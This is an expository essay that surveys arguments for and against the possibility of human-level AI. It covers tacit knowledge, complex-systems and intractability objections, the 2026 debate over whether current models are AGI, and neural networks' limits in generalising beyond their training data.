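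Cyc is good evidence that people cannot write common sense down. But the claim that tacit knowledge resists encoding requires that nothing could encode it, whether or not anyone can describe it. A violinist's skill is presumably stored in her nervous system, so it already has some physical form, even if she can't put it into words.

Neural networks can learn skills that nobody can put into words. Almost everyone can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but nobody can write down a rule for doing so from the brightness of each point. People tried for decades to program this kind of recognition by hand before networks learned it from labelled examples. The networks' knowledge is stored in their weights, where it is about as hard to put into words as it is in people. To train a network in a skill, engineers need examples of the skill or a way to score attempts at it, but they don't need to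 understand how the skill works.

Denning accepts part of this. He expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own, which people will be unable to read, just as machines cannot read ours. But if a network's weights can hold tacit knowledge, computers can have knowledge that nobody can articulate. His remaining claim is that they can never have human tacit knowledge, or anything that would serve the same function.

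Dreyfus had anticipated this. In the 1980s he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, were more hopeful about neural networks than about programs made of rules, but they worried about how networks would generalise. Countless rules fit any set of examples. People agree on which one is natural because they have similar brains, bodies and needs, and a network that lacked these might generalise in ways that strike people as absurd. In machine-learning terms, the brothers doubted that a network without a human body would have the right inductive bias. The worry is serious, but researchers can test how far it is justified by training networks and seeing how they generalise.

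Some of Denning's examples concern experience rather than ability. He writes that a robot without a biological body could not grasp how a musician feels when playing, or how the audience feels. That may be true, but under a definition based on doing tasks, it matters only if the robot would also play worse or judge less well what moves an audience.

It is also unclear how much of a body is necessary. Turing cited Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before she was two and later wrote books, as proof that education does not depend on working eyes and ears. Her case shows that a person can become highly educated after losing most of the usual sources of tacit knowledge. But she still had touch, hunger and pain, so her case leaves open whether a mind could do without a body altogether.

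Dreyfus argued mainly against programs that follow explicit rules, while Denning's argument covers every computer that lacks a biological body. Neither argument would rule out an artificial organism, and the fact that nobody can describe something is too weak a reason to conclude that no computer can have it. Whether today's language models are limited by having learned mostly from text is a separate question.

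### The brain as a complex system

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, rests on a claim about mathematics. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reduces their argument to a few steps:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
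3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

"Complex" is a technical term here. A complex system is, among other things, *non-ergodic*. In an ergodic process, watching one example for a long time gives the same averages as watching many examples at once. For instance, a die rolled a million times gives much the same frequencies as a million dice rolled once. A human life is non-ergodic because one accident or marriage can change everything after it. Complex systems are also *non-Markovian*, which means that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. In a conversation, a remark may refer to something from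 an hour or ten years ago.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They regard mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and think language shows the problem most clearly. In their view, conversations vary so much, and depend so much on history and intention, that no fixed distribution exists from which to draw adequate training examples. They add that an approximate model is not good enough because its errors grow exponentially.

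William Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith never prove the impossibility they claim. As an example of mathematical impossibility, they cite Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing showed that such a program would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. According to Rapaport, they show only that no *currently known* mathematics can model complex systems as exactly as they demand. They reply that the necessary advance would have to exceed the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that it will never come. That is an appeal to authority, and people before Newton and Leibniz could have said much the same about calculus.

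Rapaport also points out that they overlook possibilities in a simpler case. They write that there are three types of logic a Turing machine can compute, but he names three more, one of which researchers at their own university had used in AI for about 40 years.

His other main objection is to the idea that AGI requires an exact model of a brain. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means doing what it does in the same way, from simulating it, which means producing the same results by any method. Most AI researchers want only the results. A machine also doesn't have to match any particular brain, because people's abilities vary and it only has to fall within the human range. People misunderstand puns and freeze in emergencies too, so Landgrebe and Smith are asking machines to be more reliable than humans.

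What about errors that grow exponentially? A small example shows why they need not be fatal. Start with a number between 0 and 1, and keep replacing it by

$$x \mapsto 4x(1-x)$$

If each number x in a sequence is followed by 4x(1 − x), starting from 0.3 or 0.3001 gives the same first three results to two decimal places: 0.84, 0.54 and 0.99. By the twelfth step, one sequence has reached 0.55 and the other 0.15, and from then on neither can be used to predict the other. Yet for almost every starting point, the sequence spends a third of its time below 0.25 and a third above 0.75. A model with a slightly wrong starting point therefore fails completely as a forecast but still behaves like the system it models. The same is true of a simulated brain that drifts away from the original brain.

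Landgrebe and Smith could answer, correctly, that this rule is ergodic and the brain is not. This makes a brain's habits harder to learn from averages. But dependence on the distant past doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning them, because the model can take the past as part of its input. A transformer does this when it uses a name from many pages earlier to choose the next word. The model must then handle much longer inputs, and it will have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs of that length.

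Landgrebe and Smith's strongest argument is about training examples. If the world keeps producing situations unlike earlier ones, a learner that does well only on its training distribution will keep failing. This is a good reason to ask how well networks generalise, and Rapaport agreed that statistical learning alone might not be enough. But people face the same unpredictable world with only partial and often mistaken models of it. Rapaport argues that a mind has to leave most things out because it would otherwise be overwhelmed by detail. If incomplete models are enough for people, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why they could not be enough for a machine.

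They say their conclusion applies to every kind of machine, and they also deny that people could engineer living things. But their reasoning applies only where the builders need a model that predicts the finished system's behaviour. Rapaport points out that their own examples of systems that mathematics cannot fully model include turbulence and steam engines, and engineers build steam engines anyway.

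### A claimed proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offer a proof that human-like intelligence cannot feasibly be produced by learning from data about humans. They don't dispute that thinking is a kind of computation, and they consider that idea useful for studying the mind. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has as much perfect data as she can use and any learning method that anyone could ever invent. They conclude that even she would fail, because the time required grows too fast as the problem gets larger.

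Their learning problem, called AI-by-Learning, has these ingredients:

- $s$ is a situation, described by a string of length $n$.
- $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation $s$.
- $D$ is a probability distribution that produces pairs of situations and behaviours. The learner can draw as many examples from it as it has time for.
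- $K$ is a limit on the length of the program that the learner may produce.

The learner has to find a program $A$, no longer than $K$, such that

$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If ten behaviours are possible and two of them are human-like, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin $\varepsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. With $n = 100$ and $d = 2$, the margin is one in ten thousand, so a success rate of 20.01% would be enough. The learner may also fail on most attempts, so long as its chance of success does not shrink too fast either. This requirement is much weaker than real human-like behaviour, which makes the result stronger, because if meeting even this requirement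 is intractable, achieving real human-like behaviour must be too.

"Intractable" means that no method solves the problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. For $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$.

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a reduction. They argue that anyone who could solve it quickly could also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already have good reason to think intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies examples that each pair a string of bits $x$ with a single bit $y$, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which.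 The reduction runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call each $x$ a "situation" and each $y$ the "human-like behaviour" in it. There are two possible behaviours, 0 and 1, and one of them is right, so a random guesser scores one half.
3. Run the learning method on these examples and test the program it produces on fresh ones.
4. If a perfect short program exists, the method should find one that clearly beats one half. (If it succeeds only some of the time, run it repeatedly.)
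5. If no short program does noticeably better than chance, the method cannot find one that does.
6. So the test reveals which of the two is true, and it does so quickly.
7. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, on assumptions that most computer scientists accept. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

The testing step is cheap. If the margin is one percentage point, 40,000 fresh examples are enough to tell a real advantage from luck.

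Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI systems people build in the near future are "at best decoys" that give a distorted picture of human thought. In a summary on ScienceBlog, Guest said "there is no conceivable method of achieving what big tech companies promise", and van Rooij gave the example of a conversation in which someone draws on a remark from half a lifetime ago.

### What the proof leaves out

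The reduction is sound if AI-by-Learning means learning from *any* distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The problem is that the argument treats arbitrary strings of bits as "situations" and "behaviours". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that $D$ means the distribution of human behaviour in the informal explanation but any quickly sampled distribution in the formal proof. A method might learn human behaviour very well but fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, in which case it would be of no use in the reduction.

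To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy applies the same argument to classifying photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with labels for what each photograph shows. If "situation" is replaced with "photograph" and "human-like behaviour" with "correct label", every step of the proof still applies. Learning to classify ImageNet photographs should then be intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The argument would even imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable, although this only requires averaging the brightness of the pixels and comparing the result with a threshold.

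The mistake is to treat the worst case as the actual case. Guerzhoy draws an analogy with SAT, a puzzle in which each of many variables must be set to "true" or "false" so as to satisfy a list of conditions. Computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every SAT puzzle, but a fast method is known for puzzles in which each condition involves only two variables. The general difficulty of SAT therefore does not show that a particular puzzle is hard. Similarly, distributions produced by good encryption are thought to be practically impossible to learn, but there is no reason to suppose that human behaviour resembles them. Human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs of real scenes have regular structure at every scale.

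Van Rooij and colleagues require that a computer be able to sample from $D$ in polynomial time. Guerzhoy says that they treat this restriction as significant. It excludes some distributions but still allows a great many that look nothing like human behaviour, including ones that produce gibberish no person would utter. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that their result is a lower bound because Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions, and the real task could only be harder. Perfect data make her task easier, but having to cope with every possible distribution makes it harder, perhaps vastly so, and the result is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

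To repair the proof, someone would have to show that the distribution of *human* behaviour is itself intractable to learn. That would require a mathematical definition of the distribution, which nobody has. The paper does not formally define "human-like" either.

One possible repair starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms by hand, including ones whose results are very hard to predict. If human behaviour includes the outputs of every possible algorithm, parts of it are unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts this would work, because people have little working memory and usually do long calculations on paper, and data that included the intermediate steps might be much easier to learn from. A learner could not predict messages that someone had encrypted with a secret random key, but no other person could either, so this failure would hardly count against human-level intelligence.

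A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but some methods do far better than others on a particular kind of problem. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, so it detected the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs well. There may be a bias that suits human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has ruled out such a bias, not that one exists or will be found.

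In the later *Taxonomizing* paper, Guerzhoy raises a broader difficulty for anyone who thinks both that ordinary physics produced human-level language and that no physical process could tractably do so. Life on Earth did produce it, so either problems that look intractable are actually tractable, which most computer scientists doubt, or something exponentially unlikely happened here. A selection effect could explain why we find ourselves on the planet where it happened, but that is a very unlikely event to assume in support of a conjecture about computers.

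Children are a more direct counterexample to the claim that nothing could learn human-like behaviour from experience. A child learns to behave like a person within about twenty years, largely by watching, listening to and dealing with other people. Evolution gave children brains with an excellent inductive bias for the task, and they also learn by acting, not only from a record of what others did. The theorem does not establish whether engineers can find a starting point and a supply of data that work as well, because it covers quickly sampled distributions as a class and not the particular one that people produce.

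## The claim that AI has already reached human level

If a machine with human-level intelligence already exists, we don't need arguments about brains or theorems to show that one is possible. Four San Diego professors argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current models are AGI (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and conclude that the leading large language models meet it.

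### The case from behaviour

People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do. An examiner, for example, finds out whether a student understands chemistry by asking her questions. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. According to the Daily Nous blog post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that no single test is decisive and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But they think humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly does not, although it is superhuman at sums.

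They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in her summary for their university:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models of the time had reached expert level. They don't require the superhuman level, because hardly any human would reach it.

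In an experiment reported in March 2025, judges exchanged messages with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then had to say which was human. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on a wider set of tasks, including captioning pictures, estimating colours and predicting where a viewer would look. It found that the gap between people and AI was narrowing, but not that it had closed.

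The evidence of expert-level performance matters more than the evidence that machines can pass for humans, because passing for a human doesn't require being able to do what humans do. A fraud can pass for a doctor in casual conversation, and a machine might be identified as a machine because it is too good at arithmetic.

### World models, bodies, goals and learning

Some critics say LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how the physical world works. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, an LLM that can answer what would happen if you put a cake in the freezer instead of the oven has at least part of a world model. Ali Hasan, commenting on the blog post, objected that this conflicts with an argument by the philosopher John Searle that Chen and colleagues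 do not address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but uses a rulebook to answer Chinese messages so well that people outside the room think he speaks it. The man could answer questions about cakes and freezers too, but Searle held that he would understand none of them. Like the similar objection to brain emulations, Searle's argument is about what the man understands, not what he can do.

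Chen and colleagues argue that requiring a body for intelligence is a bias in favour of humans. They point out that we would call an alien intelligent if it talked to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is a poor example because he did have a body, as another commenter, Will Conner, pointed out. The alien is a better example, but the philosopher Daniel Story found a problem with it. Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do, so they can hardly object when a critic's standard is centred on humans. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks humans perform, the alien could be brilliant and still not meet their definition.

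Story is right that the definition shifts. Chen and colleagues could fix this by excluding tasks that need a body, but they would then be claiming only that AI can do almost all the thinking a person can do at a keyboard. *Turing cycles* (2026), another response to the article, identifies a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term to which many researchers attach further requirements.

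Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not form their own goals, and that even coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare such a system to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. Conner replied that an oracle might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, because general intelligence may require forming new goals when a situation changes. The definition based on tasks gives him some support, since noticing what needs doing is also a cognitive task. A manager who solved every problem her staff brought her, but never noticed one herself, would be bad at her job.

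Children learn to talk from far less language than an LLM needs. Chen and colleagues answer that a player who took ten years to become a chess master is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up Go, the fast learner would probably be good at it long before the other. Learning speed therefore has to matter to anyone who counts learning a new job as a cognitive task. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, demands even more. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes him as saying that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite having read far less.

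LLMs also state falsehoods with confidence. Chen and colleagues reply that we do not call people unintelligent for having false memories and biases. One commenter objected that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics she is unsure about, while an LLM's mistakes are hard to predict. Researchers can test this objection by measuring how well models predict their own mistakes.

### Does behaviour show enough?

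Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, and at greater length in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. One of their complaints is about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Each benchmark isolates a narrow skill, and developers have strong financial reasons to train models on similar material. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite a study of medical models that stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, but became unstable when the questions changed slightly. If a model can still give the right diagnosis without the scan, its score probably does not measure skill at reading scans.

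Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But this is a forecast, and it depends partly on how quickly businesses adopt AI. A very capable machine would also have little effect on productivity if few firms had learned to use it.

They also object that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported training pigeons to tell photographs containing people from photographs without them. The pigeons could also sort photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they could reason about people. In a more recent example, LLMs and people judged the reliability of news sources and often gave the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgement,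 while the models kept giving confident answers.

This difference is important, but researchers found it by studying behaviour, comparing how people and models responded to the same difficult cases. The example shows that agreement on a narrow test can mislead, which is a reason to test more widely, but not to reject behaviour as evidence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which Quattrociocchi and his co-authors cite with approval, is also about behaviour, since it measures how well an agent achieves goals across a broad range of environments.

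Some of their evidence about the models' limits is also out of date. They discounted AI's success on open mathematical problems partly because some of the problems were obscure. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as black boxes. He argues that we know how LLMs work, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, whereas we do not fully know how human minds produce behaviour. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, so we need not suppose that they are also intelligent. He holds that establishing AGI would require evidence that the known mechanism could not fully account for a system's behaviour.

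No machine could pass this test unless it broke the laws of physics, because everything a machine does follows from how it works. Vannacci accepts that AGI may be possible in principle, but by his test nobody could ever recognise it. By the same test, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

"Predicting the next piece of text" also describes what developers trained the network to do, not how it does it. To continue a proof, a network might recall a similar one or work out what follows. Leon Bergen, one of the four San Diego professors, says researchers still lack a detailed account of how LLMs' abilities emerged.

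Vannacci has a point about rival explanations for a correct answer. When a stranger solves a hard problem, we assume she worked it out, because few people have memorised thousands of solutions. An LLM may have trained on the same problem, so its answer is weaker evidence that it worked out the solution, unless the problem is new.

### A table of every answer

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied to Chen and colleagues with an old thought experiment about a table that lists a good reply to everything a person could type, given the conversation so far. A program that looked up its replies in this table could do any task that people can do through a keyboard, but nobody would call the program intelligent, only the people who wrote the entries. Maudlin concluded that being able to do the tasks cannot be what makes something intelligent.

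He thinks we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they are like us. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but would have to look more carefully after learning that somebody nearby was making convincing fakes. In the same way, the fact that a computer did not grow up or go to school is relevant to whether we should credit it with intelligence.

A common answer is that the table would be too large to exist. Take only messages of 100 characters, using nothing but 26 letters and the space. The number of them is

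$$27^{100} \approx 10^{143}$$

Most of these messages are gibberish, but even the meaningful ones outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, which contains about $10^{80}$. There are about $10^{100}$ questions of the form "What is A times B?" in which A and B each have 50 digits.

Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant to his question, which is what "intelligence" means, and he is right. Anyone who defines intelligence purely by tasks has to accept that the table would be intelligent or, if they find that absurd, add a condition about how the system works.

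The size matters a great deal, though, when we ask how an actual system works. Suppose a program has room for $10^{20}$ stored answers, far more than any LLM has weights, and we test it on multiplications of 50-digit numbers chosen at random. The chance that it has stored the answer to any one of them is at most

$$\frac{10^{20}}{10^{100}} = 10^{-80}$$

If it keeps getting them right, it is not looking them up. It must have a method for working them out.

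Passing this test shows that a system has a general method for one kind of question. It does not prove intelligence, because a calculator program could also pass, and a calculator has methods for very few kinds of question. LLMs give sensible replies to long messages on almost any subject. Most of these messages have never been typed before, and no table could hold them all. LLMs might still rely on shallow methods, such as recalling a similar passage and changing the names. To find out, testers can ask questions on which such shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

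Maudlin also says LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table cannot show that they are unintelligent, because LLMs do not work like the table.

### The announcements of September 2026

The claim that AGI is already here predates 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made it in a 2023 essay, because LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a model that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He also separates how general a system is from how good it is, and considers the first LLMs general, though barely articulate. If AGI means only generality, it doesn't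 have to be at human level, and his claim is compatible with the 27% score that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed it had reached AGI, and told reporters that people might later date AGI's arrival to about this time. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said the company had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He considered it a minor detail whether a model remembers by changing its weights or by writing notes, as long as it can learn from its user and adapt.

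Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February. Nvidia's financial interest doesn't make Huang wrong, but he gave no definition to check his claim against. Information Age reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

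Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop the definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues used, but in this argument he used ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like tests of superhuman ability.

On 10 September the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of specialist questions. These percentages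 are hard to interpret without human scores, since hardly anyone could answer half the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but many office workers can operate a computer competently.

The society could cite only earlier GPT models, not Astra itself, for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers cannot explain by how they designed it. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof did not count as Astra's achievement either, because a stronger internal model had generated it and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

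The society concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Among the tests it lists, the Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, while Turing's test requires only typing. Someone who thinks intelligence doesn't need a body has no reason to accept the Coffee Test, so the choice of test depends largely on how intelligence is defined.

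Statements since then have disagreed just as much. On 8 October the investor Nathan Benaich predicted in his annual *State of AI Report* that AGI would arrive in 2027, which implies that it had not arrived with Astra. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich did not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could grade the prediction. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a survey of experts and skilled forecasters, which defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The respondents' median date was 2050. They answered in April and May, before Astra's release, and might give an earlier date now. Even someone who believes Astra is AGI could agree that it had not met LEAP's definition.

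By November some experts had turned to a later milestone, superintelligent AI. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that they thought it might arrive as soon as 2027.

### Words and facts

Much of this dispute is about what "intelligence" means. Chen and colleagues and their critics mostly agree that the models of early 2026 had no bodies, needed far more text than a child hears and seldom acted unless someone gave them a task. They disagree about whether such a system should count as generally intelligent, which no experiment will settle. Maudlin's disagreement with Chen and colleagues is partly about meaning too, namely whether intelligence is the ability to do certain things or the ability to do them in a certain way.

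Whether a model can do almost all human cognitive tasks is a question of fact, once people agree on a list of tasks and a standard. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. Anyone with access to Astra can look for failures of this kind. A few would be compatible with "almost all", but a long and varied list would not.

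Critics also raise a factual objection, that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" which only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues' expert-level evidence counts against a simple version of this objection, because it includes results from olympiads, whose organisers set new problems every year. Chen and colleagues add that critics who demand revolutionary discoveries ask more of machines than we ask of individual people. A critic can reply that even a new olympiad problem combines familiar ideas, and that an LLM would fail if it had to go further beyond its training data.

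## The argument that networks are confined to their training data

Critics who make this argument mostly accept that a machine could think as well as a person, but doubt that neural networks have shown it. Their reason is that a network can do well on inputs similar to its training examples and badly on less similar ones. Gary Marcus has argued this since the 1990s, and his best-known example is small enough to work through by hand.

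### Copying odd numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them copied them perfectly. He then trained one on only the even numbers, which all end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it returned nine 1s and a 0. Adding hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) or changing the learning rate made no difference. Adults who saw a five-digit version of the puzzle copied the last digit along with the rest.

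Four digits are enough to show why the network fails. The training examples are the eight even numbers from 0000 to 1110. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out the hidden layer, so that each output is just a weighted sum of the four input digits. The last output is

$$y_4 = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4$$

To copy the last digit, the network needs $w_4 = 1$ and the other weights at zero. Suppose the weights start at 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first example is 1010. The output is $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$, and the right answer is 0. With squared error, the slope for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input, which gives 1.4, 0, 1.4 and 0. Gradient descent with a step of 0.05 lowers $w_1$ to 0.23 and $w_3$ to 0.33. It leaves $w_4$ at 0.1 because the last digit was 0.

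That digit is 0 in every training example, so $w_4$ never changes. The other three weights shrink towards zero, since the right answer for this output is always 0. After training, the last output is $0.1 \times x_4$. For the input 1111 (15), the last output is 0.1, which rounds to 0, so the network returns 1110 (14).

By then the other three outputs have learned to copy, but this doesn't help the fourth, because gradient descent adjusts the weights leading into an output using only that output's error. With a hidden layer, the weights into the fourth output do change during training, but only in ways that make it better at producing 0.

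Marcus argues that people generalise differently from the network, and that more training of the same sort would not make it generalise as they do. He doesn't call the network wrong in any absolute sense, since "the last digit is always 0" is true of all its training examples. He got a similar result with sentences. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", a network could not complete "a blicket is a" with the new word, and he argues that training on 999 words would not help with the thousandth. He also gave a network some background by first training it to copy all ten digits, odd numbers included, and then training it to reverse the digits of even numbers. It still could not reverse odd ones. People who see that WXH becomes HXW can work out that SOC becomes COS without any training on S, O and C.

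The network would generalise if its four outputs had to share a single weight $w$, so that each output was $w$ times its own digit. Training on the first three digits would set $w$ to 1, and the last output would then copy a 1 correctly even though its digit was never 1 in training. Convolutional networks and transformers share weights across positions in roughly this way. Marcus considered a similar device, a single copying unit that moves along the string. He agreed that it would work, but held that it was a symbolic program ("copy each digit in turn") built out of network parts. That objection matters for his dispute with psychologists who wanted to do without symbols, but he still accepted that such a network could generalise in this way.

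Generalisation also depends on how the input is encoded. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) proves that a broad class of learners, including networks trained by gradient descent, cannot learn to recognise that two items are the same if each possible item has its own input unit. Its experiments found partial generalisation when items shared units. LLMs split an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces that appeared in their training data, so "blicket" is not a wholly new input for them, whereas it was for the 1998 network.

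So the example shows a limit of networks whose weights are all trained separately. But the repair came from an engineer's assumption that every position follows the same rule, not from the training data.

### Straight lines

Other failures occur even when every weight has had plenty of training. A network of ReLU units computes a function made of straight pieces, with a bend wherever some unit switches on or off. Past the last bend, the function continues in a straight line.

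Take a network that has learned $y = x^2$ from examples between −1 and 1. Writing $r$ for the ReLU, one good solution with four units is

$$f(x) = 0.5\,r(x) + r(x - 0.5) + 0.5\,r(-x) + r(-x - 0.5)$$

This is exact at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and off by at most 0.0625 between those points. At $x = 3$ it gives $1.5 + 2.5 = 4$, but the right answer is 9.

A larger network with more examples could use shorter pieces. If they were 0.1 long and joined points on the curve, the error between −1 and 1 would never exceed 0.0025, but the answer at 3 would only improve to 4.8. However short the pieces, the slope of the last one stays below 2, so the answer at 3 stays below 5. More data from the same range therefore makes the network more accurate within that range but does little to correct its answer at 3. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), which fits the same curve between −3 and 3, says that a network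 does the same calculation on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, so it produces a wildly wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that the outputs of ReLU networks became almost perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range, so the last bend doesn't usually lie far outside the data. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. The paper's theorem covers an idealised case, an infinitely wide two-layer network trained in infinitely small steps, but the experiments showed the same behaviour in ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

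Some tasks do need straight lines, though. Xu and colleagues proved that such a network learns a linear rule, correct at any distance, if its examples cover every direction. (If camels appear only in deserts, the direction "camel in snow" is missing.) They also showed how to use this for harder tasks, such as finding the shortest route to a town. The length of that route can be found by adding, for each neighbouring town, the shortest distance to the neighbour and the length of the last stretch of road, then taking the smallest total. Only the adding is linear, so here again somebody who knew about the task supplied the other part, by building the minimum into the network. That leaves the network only the adding to learn, and with suitable training such networks can find shortest routes on maps larger than any in their training data.

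### What the data cannot settle

ReLU networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines beyond their training data, while other networks extrapolate differently. A more basic problem applies to every learner, which is that many rules fit the same examples but differ elsewhere. Identifiability is the question of whether data can single out the right rule.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) begins with the sine wave, which repeats every $2\pi$. A certain polynomial of degree nine matches the sine to within about 1% between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $3\pi$ the polynomial is about 796 and the sine is 0. A network trained on the sine between $-\pi$ and $\pi$ fitted it there with an error of 0.3%, but from $\pi$ to $3\pi$ its average error was 156% of the average size of the right answer.

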